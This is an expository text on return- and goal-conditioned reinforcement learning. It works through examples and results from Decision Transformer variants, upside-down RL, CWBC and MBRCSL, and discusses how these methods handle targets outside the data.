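An agent with a *world model*, a network that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, might seem less dependent on familiar goals because it could search for a way to reach any state. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained several world models on four standard tasks and then changed the goals. The new tasks combined familiar positions and actions in ways that were rare in the training data.

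To separate vision errors from prediction errors, the researchers gave some models the true positions of the objects instead of images. Planning with these models worked as well as before, or better, when the new task involved moving through free space. It consistently got worse when the agent had to handle objects, and prediction errors in those tasks often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

In one task, the recorded expert pushes a T-shaped block to a target, so it moves toward the block whenever the two are far apart. A model can predict these recordings well while making little use of the action it receives. When the new goal was to avoid the block, the model failed, although this required only ordinary movement. Across the four original tasks, Nam and colleagues found that changing the action affected the predictions less in regions where the expert's behaviour was highly constrained.

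These experiments test goals that a capable agent could reach, and the failures show that an agent missing a goal is weak evidence that the goal is unreachable. The experiments don't show whether an agent sent to a locked room would wait by the door, wander off or keep pushing against the wall.

### Choosing a substitute

If the agent cannot reach the commanded goal, a program could send it to a similar goal that it can reach. The simplest measure of similarity is straight-line distance between coordinates. Gajewski and colleagues use the negative of this distance as the reward in one version of their tasks. This is reasonable when nothing blocks the way, but in a building, the nearest reachable goal by this measure can be on the wrong side of a wall.

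Take two rooms on a grid, with the left room in columns 1 to 4 and the right room in columns 6 to 9. A wall fills column 5 except for a doorway in row 8. A robot at column 1, row 1, or (1, 1), can move one cell horizontally or vertically per step. The user sends it to (6, 1), just behind the wall, but pallets cover that cell and the floor around it. There are three candidate substitutes:

- **A**, at (4, 1), is on the robot's side of the wall, opposite the goal.
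- **B**, at (9, 1), is in the right room, beyond the pallets.
- **D**, at (4, 8), is beside the doorway on the robot's side.

The step counts to the goal ignore the pallets, since otherwise nothing could reach it:

| Candidate | Straight-line distance to goal | Steps to goal, door open | Steps to goal, door locked | Steps from robot, door open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 16 | No route | 3 |
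| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| D | 7.3 | 9 | No route | 10 |

With the door open, choosing by straight-line distance gives A. But a robot at A is in the wrong room and would need to go seven steps up, two across and seven down to reach the goal. Choosing by the number of steps to the goal gives B, which is probably what the user would want.

The choice of candidate depends on which steps the program counts. When exploring, Bagaria and colleagues' agents draw several goals at random, favouring novel ones, and pursue the one with the highest learned value, which is roughly the easiest to reach from where they are. That rule would probably select A from these three candidates, because the robot can reach it in three steps. The rule is sensible for choosing what to practise, but it ignores how far the candidate is from the user's goal. Direction can also matter, as in the sword game, where the agent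 can gain a sword but cannot go back to having none.

In practice, the program would have to learn the number of steps from data, perhaps through the kind of value function that Yang and Pajarinen describe. If no recording crosses the doorway, relabelling provides no distances between the rooms. Within each room, cells two columns apart in the same row are two steps apart. A network could extend that pattern through the wall and estimate that A is two steps from the goal, which is the mistake that counting steps was supposed to avoid.

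Distances in a learned representation can also be misleading. One of Nam and colleagues' tasks has two rooms joined by a narrow passage. When they changed the goals, the models predicted movements more accurately, but planning from images got worse, while planning with the true positions remained stable. Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned representation distorts differences between states that matter for planning, even when the models' predictions are accurate.

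If the door is locked, the robot can no longer get to B, and neither A nor D has a route to the goal. Step counts can't rank A and D, because every state the robot can reach is infinitely far from the goal. The program could count steps as if the door were open, which favours D (9 steps) over A (16), or return to straight-line distance, which favours A.

The better choice depends on why the user wanted the robot at the goal. If someone is bringing a key, the robot should wait at D. If the robot only has to pick up a radio signal from behind the wall, A is better. The goal's coordinates don't include the user's reason, so even with a perfect map the robot could not tell which position is better.

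When a goal has several parts, dropping an impossible part can make the rest useless, although it seems an easier compromise. Bagaria and colleagues' agents, for example, can combine simple goals into one such as reaching a door while holding its key. If the agent can't get the key and the program drops that part, the agent goes to a door that it can't open.

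## Commanding more than has been achieved in order to learn

If a user asks a robot to run too fast and it falls over, the command has failed. During training, the same fall does little harm, and excessive commands occasionally produce a better run than any before. An agent that collects its own data can add that run to its training set, which brings similar commands within the range of its data. Srivastava and colleagues call this "exploration through generalization".

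Agents trained with upside-down reinforcement learning depend on being commanded to achieve more than they have so far. The training loss rewards accurate imitation of whatever the agent did, whether its return was high or low. The program instead pushes returns upward by storing only the best episodes so far and commanding slightly more than the best of them typically earned.

### Setting the next target

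After each round of training, the program chooses new commands in three steps:

1. It selects a fixed number of the highest-return episodes in the store.
2. It sets the desired number of steps to the average length of those episodes.
3. It draws each target return uniformly between M and M + S, where M is the mean of their returns and S is the standard deviation.

Suppose the store holds four episodes with returns of 46, 58, 62 and 74, and the program selects all of them. Then M is 60 and S is 10. The agent runs four new episodes:

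| Target | Achieved return |
|---|---|
| 61 | 55 |
| 64 | 66 |
| 67 | 40 |
| 69 | 78 |

Of the eight episodes, the program keeps the four with the highest returns: 62, 66, 74 and 78. M rises to 70 and S falls to about 6.3, so the next targets lie between 70 and 76.3. The network then trains on the new store, which now includes an example of how to earn 78.

None of the first four targets exceeded the best stored return of 74, so they are less ambitious than they may seem. M + S can exceed the best selected return only if the worst selected episode is further from the mean than the best one is. Under this rule, the agent mostly has to achieve reliably the returns it has so far achieved only occasionally. New records come partly from chance, because the agent samples its actions from the network's probabilities.

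The number of selected episodes controls how optimistic the rule is. If the program had selected only the best two episodes at the start, the targets would have been between 68 and 74. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a poor choice of exploratory commands can slow learning or stop it, because the new episodes have to differ meaningfully from the old ones.

### What a failed attempt contributes

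One success among many failures can be enough in training if failures do little harm, as in a simulator, but every episode matters in deployment. Accordingly, Srivastava and colleagues add an extra amount to M when they command an agent during exploration, but command only M when they evaluate it.

Later data can also correct a bad response to an exploratory command, but the failed episode helps only indirectly, because relabelling removes its original command. In the example above, the episode that had a target of 67 and earned 40 isn't even stored, because four other episodes were better. The network's response to 67 improves once some episode earns about 67, whatever its command was. If no episode gets close, the agent can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

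### Reward-Conditioned Policies

In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed a similar method at about the same time. Their program keeps recent episodes whether they went well or badly, and discards the oldest when the store is full. Failures therefore remain in the training data for a while and help the network distinguish actions that lead to low returns from those that lead to high ones.

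They derive the targets from an optimisation problem: maximise the average return while keeping the distribution of trajectories and returns close to the recorded one. The solution draws a target Z with probability

p\*(Z) ∝ p(Z) × exp(Z / β)

where p(Z) is how often Z occurs in the data. The exponential factor favours high returns, more strongly when β is small, but a return that never occurs still has a probability of zero.

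In practice, Kumar and colleagues use a normal distribution, which has no such limit. If the recorded returns are normal with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and β is 10, the formula gives a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and the same standard deviation. About 2% of the targets then exceed 90, compared with about 0.1% of the recorded returns. With the same recorded mean and standard deviation, Srivastava and colleagues' rule would never give a target above 70.

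The program updates the normal distribution using a *soft maximum* of the observed values, log Σ exp(Z). For returns of 46, 58, 62 and 74, this is almost exactly 74, so the targets follow the best results rather than the typical ones. Kumar and colleagues also evaluate their agents at one standard deviation above the mean target, a more ambitious command than M.

After about 2,000 rounds of training, the agent achieved returns similar to the targets. Those targets came from the current distribution, so the result applies only to the range in which the agent had been practising.

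A second version of the method commands an *advantage* instead of a return. The advantage is how much more an action should earn than the agent usually earns from that state. This version did substantially better than the return version on all the benchmark tasks, and scored 238 on LunarLander. It needs a value network to estimate the usual earnings, so it is somewhat less simple than pure supervised learning. When Kumar and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset, with no new episodes, the return version performed about as well as plain imitation.

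"Reward-Conditioned Policies" describes exploration as likely to be one of the main difficulties, since progress depends on luck and on the network generalising to higher returns. In the paper's words, "Sometimes the reward-conditioned policies might generalize successfully, and sometimes they might not."

### When the target is far above current performance

*Online Decision Transformer* trains first on a fixed dataset and then on episodes it collects itself. It sets high targets in advance instead of basing them on the agent's results. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* that this hampers learning when the initial data are poor.

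A one-step task illustrates the problem. The agent picks a number a between −1 and 1, and the reward is (a + 1)² if a is at most 0 and 1 − 2a otherwise. The best choice is 0, which earns 1. The recorded actions are all close to −1 or between 0.5 and 1, so their rewards are close to zero or negative.

Online Decision Transformer never found the peak when given a target return of 1. It learns how the action changes with the return, but improving an action requires knowing how the return changes with the action, which a value network learns. For actions near −1, the value network can detect that slightly larger actions earn slightly more, and the agent can follow that slope to the peak.

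The recorded actions above 0.5 lie on a straight line that leads exactly to the peak. But the highest recorded rewards come from the actions near −1, so a network that extrapolates from its best data need not follow that line. The agent also varied its actions by at most 0.01, so it was unlikely to find the peak by chance.

Yan and colleagues support the argument with the guarantee by Brandfonbrener and colleagues described earlier, which weakens as the commanded return becomes rarer in the data. Chebyshev's inequality limits how common high returns can be. If returns average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, at most 25% of episodes can reach 80, 6.25% can reach 100 and 1% can reach 160. The shortfall the guarantee allows therefore grows at least in proportion to the square of the target's distance from the average.

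The guarantee limits the shortfall in the worst case, so a weaker guarantee allows a bad result but doesn't force one. Their conclusion that the achieved return must fall as the target rises therefore doesn't follow for every task.

### Adding reinforcement-learning gradients

Their remedy is to train a value network Q alongside the transformer and add its advice to the loss. For a recorded action a and a predicted action â, the loss during fine-tuning becomes

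(â − a)² − 0.1 × Q(s, â)

The first term keeps the prediction close to the recorded action, and the second moves it toward actions with a higher estimated value. The value estimates come from TD3, a reinforcement learning method that trains two value networks and uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid overestimating the value.

Yan and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant), with up to 500,000 steps of new experience and five training runs per dataset. Averaging their results over the robots gives these normalised scores after fine-tuning, with the gain from fine-tuning in brackets:

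| Initial data | Online Decision Transformer | With TD3 gradients added |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 75.9 (+21.5) | 99.0 (+32.4) |
| Medium-replay | 71.9 (+26.7) | 99.9 (+51.1) |
| Random actions | 17.6 (+7.6) | 66.3 (+56.2) |

The added TD3 gradients made the most difference where the initial data were worst, as expected from the argument. On these robots, the gradients did almost as well without the imitation term, averaging 87.6 over all twelve datasets against 88.4 for the combination. On harder tasks with a robotic hand, however, the gradients alone averaged only 31.9, compared with 87.8 for the combination and 38.7 for Online Decision Transformer. But the combination scored zero in the largest mazes.

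These comparisons show that the gradients help, but they don't isolate the effect of the target. An extreme target doesn't always prevent improvement. While collecting data, the Hopper agent had a target of 7,200, twice the one used in evaluation. Starting from medium data, Online Decision Transformer gained 48.7 points and finished at 97.8, ahead of the version with TD3 gradients.

Yan and colleagues tried a more gradual target on the robotic-hand tasks, starting at the average return in the data and closing 1% of the remaining gap to the final target after every episode. This didn't help. But the schedule closes 63% of the gap in 100 episodes and 95% in 300, whether or not the agent has improved. Srivastava and colleagues' rule raises the target only after better episodes, so the experiment is only weak evidence against that rule.

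Better exploration wasn't always enough either. In another test, a policy trained on expert data controlled the early part of each episode before Online Decision Transformer took over. The agent still failed to learn to hammer a nail, though the version with TD3 gradients succeeded.

### Why repeated training can stop short of the best policy

Repeated rounds of relabelling can fail to reach the best policy, even with modest commands and unlimited data. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. It has two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1. Each action leads to the state with the same number with probability p, and to the other state otherwise. The agent takes one step, and each state is the commanded goal half the time.

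The best policy picks the action that matches the command and succeeds with probability p. Start with that policy, set p to 0.6 and run 1,000 episodes:

1. In the 500 episodes with a command of 0, the agent takes action 0. It ends in state 0 in 300 of them and in state 1 in 200.
2. In the 500 episodes with a command of 1, it takes action 1. It ends in state 1 in 300 of them and in state 0 in 200.
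3. Relabelling collects the 500 episodes that ended in state 0. Action 0 produced 300 of these and action 1 produced 200.
4. The new policy therefore responds to a command of 0 with action 0 only 60% of the time. The same happens for a command of 1.

The success rate drops from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, and further rounds leave it there. Starting from random actions leads to the same 52%. The title says "diverge", but in this example the policy settles down quickly, just not at the optimum. The loss depends on how random the environment is:

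| p | Best success rate | Success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 52% |

As in the lottery examples, relabelling credits accidental outcomes to the agent's actions.

One solution is to train only on episodes that fulfilled their original command. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method then becomes *reward-weighted regression*, an older algorithm that converges to an optimal policy. In the example with p at 0.6, the odds of choosing the right action grow by half each round, so an agent that starts at 50% reaches 60%, then 69%, and about 98% after ten rounds. But discarding every failure slows learning and leaves no examples for commands that the agent has never fulfilled, which is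 often the case for exploratory commands, at least at first.

### Convergence when outcomes are nearly certain

The 2025 paper also explains why ordinary relabelling often works in practice. In a deterministic environment, the repeated procedure converges to an optimal policy. If the environment is close enough to deterministic, the result after any fixed number of rounds is close to optimal.

Štrupl and colleagues prove similar results for endlessly repeated rounds in two special cases, one of which requires the deterministic environment to have a single optimal policy. They prove the results in general for a version, similar to Online Decision Transformer, that mixes some random action into every new policy. Their examples suggest that when the environment is further from deterministic, an arbitrarily small change in it can make the success rate change abruptly.

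These theorems assume a finite environment, unlimited episodes and a network that fits the data perfectly. If the first policy tries every action, unlimited episodes include every outcome possible from the start within the time allowed, so the data cover every feasible command at the start. The theorems therefore don't cover generalisation to returns the network has never observed. They also assume that the distribution of commands stays fixed, whereas exploratory targets rise as the agent improves.

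Štrupl and colleagues informally consider a program that favours high returns. If the only possible returns are 0 and 1, the store gradually fills with episodes that earned 1, and every command becomes 1. The method then becomes reward-weighted regression and converges.

This approach can go wrong when high returns are rare even under the best policy and attempts at them often end badly. Suppose a safe route always earns 60, and a risky one earns 100 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest. After about 2,000 attempts at the risky route, a store for the best 100 episodes contains only episodes that earned 100. The program then commands 100 every time, and the agent always takes the risky route, for an average return of 5. More episodes can't correct this, because the ones that earn nothing never enter the store.

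## Methods that make out-of-range commands harmless

A deployed robot has to cope with an excessive target the first time it receives one. A program can lower the user's target before it reaches the network, or replace it with one of its own. Researchers can also train the network to respond sensibly to extreme targets, or extend the training data to cover them.

### Clipping the target

The simplest method is to find the highest return in the dataset and replace any higher target with it. If the best recorded return is 70 and the user asks for 100, the network receives 70. This takes one line of code and no retraining.

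An agent whose target is clipped to the highest return in the dataset may still fall short of it, because few trajectories earn that return. In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, a Decision Transformer in a maze averaged 57.2 when its target was the dataset's highest return, 71.8. The maximum isn't always the best target, since RvS did better at 80% of it on the Walker2d medium data. Nguyen and colleagues also object that clipping prevents an agent from extrapolating where it could. And clipping the first target doesn't help if the best recorded return came from luck, or if the return-to-go drifts later in the episode.

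### ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning

Nguyen and colleagues change the training rather than the user's target. Their method, *ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning* (CWBC), trains more often on high-return trajectories and adds a penalty that controls how the agent responds to extreme targets.

For the weighting, the program sorts trajectories into 20 bins by return. It then picks a bin with probability proportional to

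f / (f + λ) × exp(−(r_max − r) / κ)

and draws a random trajectory from that bin. Here f is the bin's share of the dataset, r is its average return and r_max is the highest return in the data. The exponential favours high returns, while the fraction reduces the weight of bins that contain very few trajectories. On the locomotion tasks, λ is 0.01 and κ is the distance from the 90th percentile of returns to the maximum.

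Suppose every trajectory in a dataset returned 20, 60 or 100. The 90th percentile is 60, so κ is 40:

| Return | Share of the data | f / (f + λ) | Exponential | Share of training draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 0.99 | 0.14 | 14% |
| 60 | 14% | 0.93 | 0.37 | 35% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 51% |

The best 1% of trajectories now supply half of the training examples, but the network still trains on the rest.

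The penalty, which the paper calls conservative regularisation, supplies examples for targets above the data's maximum:

1. Take a trajectory from the top 5% by return.
2. Draw a random amount that is large enough to raise its return to the dataset's maximum or beyond.
3. Add this amount to the return-to-go at every step.
4. Penalise the squared difference between the action that the network predicts under the raised command and the recorded action.

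If the best recorded return is 3,000 and a trajectory earned 2,900, the random amount added to its return lies between 100 and about 3,564. The network therefore learns to respond to targets from 3,000 to about 6,464 with the actions that earned 2,900. Hindsight relabelling would never produce these examples, because it labels a trajectory only with returns that the trajectory earned.

The penalty may also give some protection against drift. In an episode of 1,000 steps, adding 2,000 to the remaining return raises RvS's average command by 2 at the start, by 4 at the halfway point and by 2,000 on the last step. A fixed shortfall of 2,000 would raise it by the same amounts. But the penalty applies only to states in good trajectories, and an agent with a large shortfall has probably reached worse states.

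Restricting the penalty to the best trajectories matters. When Nguyen and colleagues extended it to the top half of trajectories, or to the whole dataset, results on Walker2d medium-replay were poor because the network learned to output mediocre actions for extreme targets. Making the penalty ten times as strong also hurt performance.

### Results on the locomotion datasets

Nguyen and colleagues set the target to the expert's return on every dataset and averaged the scores over ten training runs:

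| Dataset | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium | 73.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 102.2 | 107.6 | 99.8 | 108.2 |
| Hopper medium | 56.6 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 108.8 | 110.0 | 95.4 | 103.4 |
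| HalfCheetah medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| Average | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

The three HalfCheetah datasets account for 70% of RvS's total gain. The largest gain was on medium-replay, where the score rose from −0.4 to 40.4. Decision Transformer gained less, as expected, because its return already stayed level at high targets. The paper defines the penalty only for RvS, so Decision Transformer's gain presumably comes from the weighting.

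For RvS, the penalty did most of the work:

| Version of RvS | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 |
| Weighting only | 61.7 |
| Penalty only | 73.1 |
| Weighting and penalty (CWBC) | 76.5 |
| Top 10% of trajectories only | 56.5 |
| Top 10% of trajectories, with penalty | 71.8 |

Weighting alone lowered the average. It improved RvS at high targets within the data's range, but the achieved return still dropped quickly for targets above that range, where the expert's return often lies. Discarding the worst 90% of trajectories hurt performance even more than weighting did, with or without the penalty.

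The pattern reversed in a set of mazes where a four-legged robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, which makes 1 the only sensible target return. The penalty left the average success rate at 18%, while the weighting raised it to 29%.

### How much of the gain is real

These RvS scores are lower than originally published because Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for each task and Nguyen and colleagues did not. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (Ding, Che and colleagues, 2023) lists the published scores for the same nine datasets, which average 71.7 for RvS. CWBC's advantage over RvS with a well-chosen target is therefore about 5 points rather than 12. That is still a good result, since CWBC needs no trial runs to find the target.

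Decision Transformer's improvement is harder to trust. Its published average in the same list is 74.7, higher than the 71.9 it reached with CWBC, so two groups' runs of Decision Transformer without CWBC differ by more than CWBC improved it.

A user who only wants a high return could get most of CWBC's benefit without a command. Imitating only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns, with no target, averaged 74.0 on these datasets. CWBC beat this by 2.5 points, mainly because of the medium-replay data, where it averaged 67.0 and imitation averaged 59.7. Conservative Q-Learning, which also takes no target, averaged 80.6 in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison.

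Nguyen and colleagues compared CWBC with clipping on the three Walker2d datasets. With the expert's return as its target, CWBC matched or beat the best score that ordinary RvS achieved with any of the four targets they tried, including the data's maximum. This supports their claim that CWBC removes the need to tune the target. It doesn't show that the penalty is better than clipping, because CWBC also uses weighting. Weighting helped with targets up to the data's maximum and failed beyond it, so an agent with weighting and a clipped target, which the paper doesn't test, might do just as well.

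They also argue that CWBC, unlike clipping, allows extrapolation, noting that it far exceeded the best return in the data on the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest. But its scores of 19.1 and 1.4 on these games are close to the 17.3 and 2.1 of imitation without a command, so these results give little sign that the high target produced the high return. CWBC's largest gain on Atari was on Breakout, where the score rose from 126.9 to 237.3 with a target equal to the highest return in the data.

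### Sampling a high but plausible target

Clipping and CWBC still need someone to supply a target return. This is awkward for an agent with many tasks, because a return of 20 is nearly perfect in Pong but poor in Breakout. Lee, Nachum and colleagues' *Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, a single network that plays 41 Atari games, therefore generates its own targets.

During training, the network learns to predict the return-to-go as well as the action. The returns are whole numbers from −20 to 100, and the network gives each of them a probability in the current situation. At test time, the program raises the probabilities of high returns, draws a target R from the result and asks the network for an action that suits it. It repeats this at every step. The score for each return is

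log P(R) + 10 × (R + 20) / 120

Every 12 extra points of return add 1 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Kumar and colleagues' formula for exploratory targets has the same form, with β equal to 12.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 50% to a return of 40, and the bonus multiplies the odds of picking 100 over 40 by 148. The program then picks 100 about three times as often as 40 if the network assigned 100 a probability of 1%, but only about 30% as often if it assigned 0.1%. The bonus multiplies the odds between any two returns by at most about 22,000, so a return with a near-zero original probability rarely becomes the target.

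Lee and colleagues also tried drawing 128 returns from the network's predictions and keeping the highest. This worked about as well and doesn't require tuning a bonus.

The largest network with return targets scored higher on 35 of the 41 games than an otherwise identical network that takes no returns. On Seaquest it averaged 5,174 points, against 1,176 without targets. These scores come from one training run per network. The comparison also doesn't show whether the way targets were chosen matters, because the other network had none. A fixed target for each game might have done as well.

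The sampling rule can also favor high returns that come from luck. If a return of 100 has a 1% probability because of a lottery, it gets the same bonus as a return of 100 that takes rare skill.

### Predicting the best return from each state

In *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) review several other Decision Transformer variants that replace the user's target with a prediction. They argue that a target should be high and should also occur in the data, and that a preset number can't reliably do both. A prediction for the current state can do both, and it falls if chance puts the agent in a bad position, so the agent doesn't keep aiming for a return it can no longer get.

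Ordinary regression would predict the average return, which is too low a target. The variant *Reinformer* instead uses *expectile regression*, which penalises estimates that are too low more than those that are too high. If u is the recorded return minus the estimate, the loss is τu² when u is positive and (1 − τ)u² when it is negative. With τ at 0.9, a state from which half of the trajectories earn 0 and half earn 100 gets an estimate of 90.

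As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the highest recorded return, even if that return came from luck. If a state leads to a return of 100 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise, a τ of 0.99 gives an estimate of 50, although the average return is 1.

*Elastic Decision Transformer* belongs to the same group and inspired Lin and colleagues to vary how much of the episode their network reads. As an agent collects rewards, its predicted return-to-go should fall. Their program goes back through the episode and keeps earlier steps only while this pattern holds. If the prediction rose, the agent had reached a state with better prospects than its earlier path suggested, so the program drops the steps before that state. This should help with the stitching problem described earlier, in which a long memory kept Decision Transformer on a recorded path.

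### The highest return with at least a given probability

Ding and colleagues let the user balance ambition against plausibility by setting a probability δ. At every step, the program aims for the highest return that recorded behaviour would reach or exceed with at least that probability.

Suppose the returns 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 are equally likely from the current state. With δ at 0.2, the target is 90, because two of the ten returns are 90 or higher. A δ of 0.1 gives a target of 100, and a δ of 0.5 gives 60. If the robot then reaches a state where the returns 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 are equally likely, a δ of 0.2 gives a target of 9. A program that started with a target of 90 and subtracted rewards as they came in would still have a target of about 90.

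The method needs a distribution of returns for each state, which an ordinary return-conditioned policy doesn't provide. Ding and colleagues therefore train one network to imitate the recorded actions and another to predict how likely each return is after a given action. The program then combines them through the same Bayes' rule that describes the ideal policy:

1. It samples a batch of actions from the imitation network.
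2. It predicts the distribution of returns after each action and averages these distributions.
3. It reads off the highest return that has at least a probability of δ.
4. It searches for the action with the highest product of two probabilities: that recorded behaviour takes the action, and that the action leads to the target or better.

For example, 20% of the recorded steps are brisk and 80% are cautious. A return of at least 90 follows 60% of the brisk steps and 10% of the cautious ones. Multiplying each step's frequency by its chance of reaching 90 gives 0.12 for brisk and 0.08 for cautious, so the agent takes the brisk step. The two products add up to 0.2, the overall probability of a return of at least 90, so 90 qualifies as a target when δ is 0.2.

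In this design the return is an output of the network, not an input, so an unfamiliar number can't make the network behave arbitrarily. The probabilities of all returns must also add up to 1, which links high returns to low ones in training. Ding and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer lacks such a link and treats each return as a separate task. When they trained it on only the best 20% of the Hopper medium-replay trajectories, it scored 77.1, compared with 77.3 on the whole dataset, so the low-return trajectories had added almost nothing to its score. Their own model dropped from 98.3 to 90.3 without those trajectories.

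On Walker2d, they tried different ways of setting the target with the same trained model:

| Target | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data's maximum at every step | 69.4 | 77.3 | 110.2 |
| Data's maximum, minus rewards received | 72.2 | 78.1 | 109.6 |
| Highest return with probability of at least 0.1 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 111.0 |

The middle row shows the result of clipping the initial target and then running the usual loop. Choosing the target at each state improved on that result most where the data were worst. The chosen target started at a moderate level, while the robot was still standing, and rose once the robot was walking. The usual loop instead lowers the target as rewards arrive.

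The full method averaged 83.2 over the nine locomotion datasets, well above CWBC's 76.5, though the scores come from different groups and the two networks differ in much more than their targets. The main drawback is the computation needed to search for each action. The search took about 8 milliseconds per action on the locomotion tasks, fast enough for about 120 actions per second.

### Luck that is too common to filter out

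Ruling out targets with a probability below δ also limits how far the agent can depart from the data. Ding and colleagues' proof implies that their theoretical policy, which samples its actions, never makes an action more than 1/δ times as likely as it was in the recorded behaviour. If δ is 0.1, an action that the behaviour policy took 1% of the time can be taken at most 10% of the time. These increases multiply over an episode, so whole trajectories can still be very unusual.

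Ding and colleagues also state that this policy's average return is never lower than the recorded behaviour's. This can be false when returns depend on chance. Suppose the recorded behaviour splits evenly between an option that always returns 0.9 and a lottery that returns 1 with a probability of 20% and 0 otherwise. One episode in ten then returns 1, so a δ of 0.1 makes 1 the target. Only the lottery can reach that target, so the agent chooses it every time and averages 0.2, while the recorded behaviour averages 0.55.

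If the lottery paid out only 1% of the time, δ would exclude the payout and the target would be 0.9. The rule therefore removes lucky returns only when they are rare. Lower values of δ raised the achieved return on both tasks where δ was varied, Walker2d medium-replay and Breakout, but these tasks involve little chance. A user with a less predictable task would have reason to choose a higher δ.

### Better actions than any on record

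Using a model to choose the target from the data can help the agent repeat the best recorded behaviour, but not find better actions. Lin and colleagues show this with a one-step task in which the reward for an action a is 1 − a². The data contain only actions further than 0.5 from zero, so every recorded reward is below 0.75. With a predicted target, Decision Transformer could not find the better actions near zero.

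A value network did help in a method called *Action Gradient*, which takes the action that Decision Transformer proposes and moves it in small steps in the direction that raises its estimated value. The method then picks the candidate action with the highest estimated value. With perfect estimates and a step size of 0.1, an action of 0.6 would become 0.48 and then 0.38, and its reward would rise from 0.64 to 0.77 and then 0.85.

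The gradient serves the same purpose as the one Yan and colleagues added to training, but it acts only at test time. Adding it to Reinformer improved results in every D4RL environment that Lin and colleagues tested except one large maze. The method requires the value network to be accurate for actions missing from the training data, which was easy in the toy task because its reward function is smooth.

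### Adding imagined trajectories to the data

Another way to handle a target beyond the data is to extend the data. A proof in *Free from Bellman Completeness* shows why this can be necessary. It uses two environments, A and B, which in their smallest version have one state, two steps and two actions, L and R. The first step gives a reward of 1 for R and 0 for L in A, and these rewards are swapped in B. The second step gives a reward of 1 for L and 0 for R in both environments.

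The recordings from machine A are L-L and R-R, and those from machine B are L-R and R-L. Every recording has a return of 1. After hindsight relabelling, both datasets contain exactly the same four examples:

| Return-to-go | Action | Source on machine A | Source on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | First step of L-L | First step of L-R |
| 1 | R | First step of R-R | First step of R-L |
| 1 | L | Second step of L-L | Second step of R-L |
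| 0 | R | Second step of R-R | Second step of L-R |

A return of 2 is feasible on both machines, but it requires R-L on machine A and L-L on machine B. A policy that sees only the state and the return-to-go can't tell the machines apart, so on at least one of them it will press the wrong button first at least half of the time. No method of choosing the target can fix this. The recordings contained the individual rewards, but relabelling replaced them with their sum.

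The paper's method, *model-based return-conditioned supervised learning* (MBRCSL), learns from the individual steps:

1. Train a dynamics model to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action.
2. Train a second network to imitate the recorded actions.
3. Start from a recorded initial state and let the two networks generate a complete imagined trajectory.
4. Keep the trajectory if its predicted return is higher than the best return in the data, and discard it otherwise.
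5. Once there are enough of these, train a return-conditioned policy on them alone, and command the highest return among them.

The imitation network chooses each action from the current state, regardless of which recording that state came from, so it can start along one recording and continue along another. A target outside the support of the original data can therefore have support in the imagined data.

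The researchers tested MBRCSL in the maze where the clipped Decision Transformer averaged 57.2. In half of the recordings, the agent took a detour to the goal, and in the other half it took the first part of a shortcut and stopped. MBRCSL averaged 91.5 over four training runs, 27% more than the best recording. Most of the improvement came from the imagined trajectories, since plain imitation of them averaged 83.0.

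They also used three simulated robot-arm tasks with two stages each, such as opening a drawer and then grasping the object inside. Each recording showed only one of the stages:

| Task | Decision Transformer | Imitation | MBRCSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 0% | 7% | 48% |
| Closed drawer | 0% | 38% | 51% |
| Blocked drawer | 0% | 61% | 68% |

The paper's rule for keeping trajectories can't apply literally to these tasks. Some recordings of the second stage already earn the highest possible return, 1, so an accurately predicted return can't exceed the best in the data. The researchers presumably kept the imagined successes that began with the first stage.

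### How errors in the model enter

The dynamics model's mistakes don't average out, because selecting for high returns favours trajectories whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose the best recorded return is 70 and the networks generate 1,000 imagined trajectories. Five combine recordings in a way that would really earn more than 70. In another ten, the model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through the corner of a wall and earn 90. The other 985 are accurate and earn 70 or less. The program keeps the 15 trajectories with predicted returns above 70, so two-thirds of the new training set is impossible, even though the model was wrong about only 1% of the trajectories.

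Setting the final command to the highest predicted return in the new data makes this worse, because the largest overestimates are likely to be among the highest predictions.

Longer episodes give the model more chances to make an error. If each prediction is right 99% of the time, about 67% of imagined trajectories are error-free after 40 steps (the length of the pick-and-place task) and about 45% after 80 steps (the length of the blocked-drawer task).

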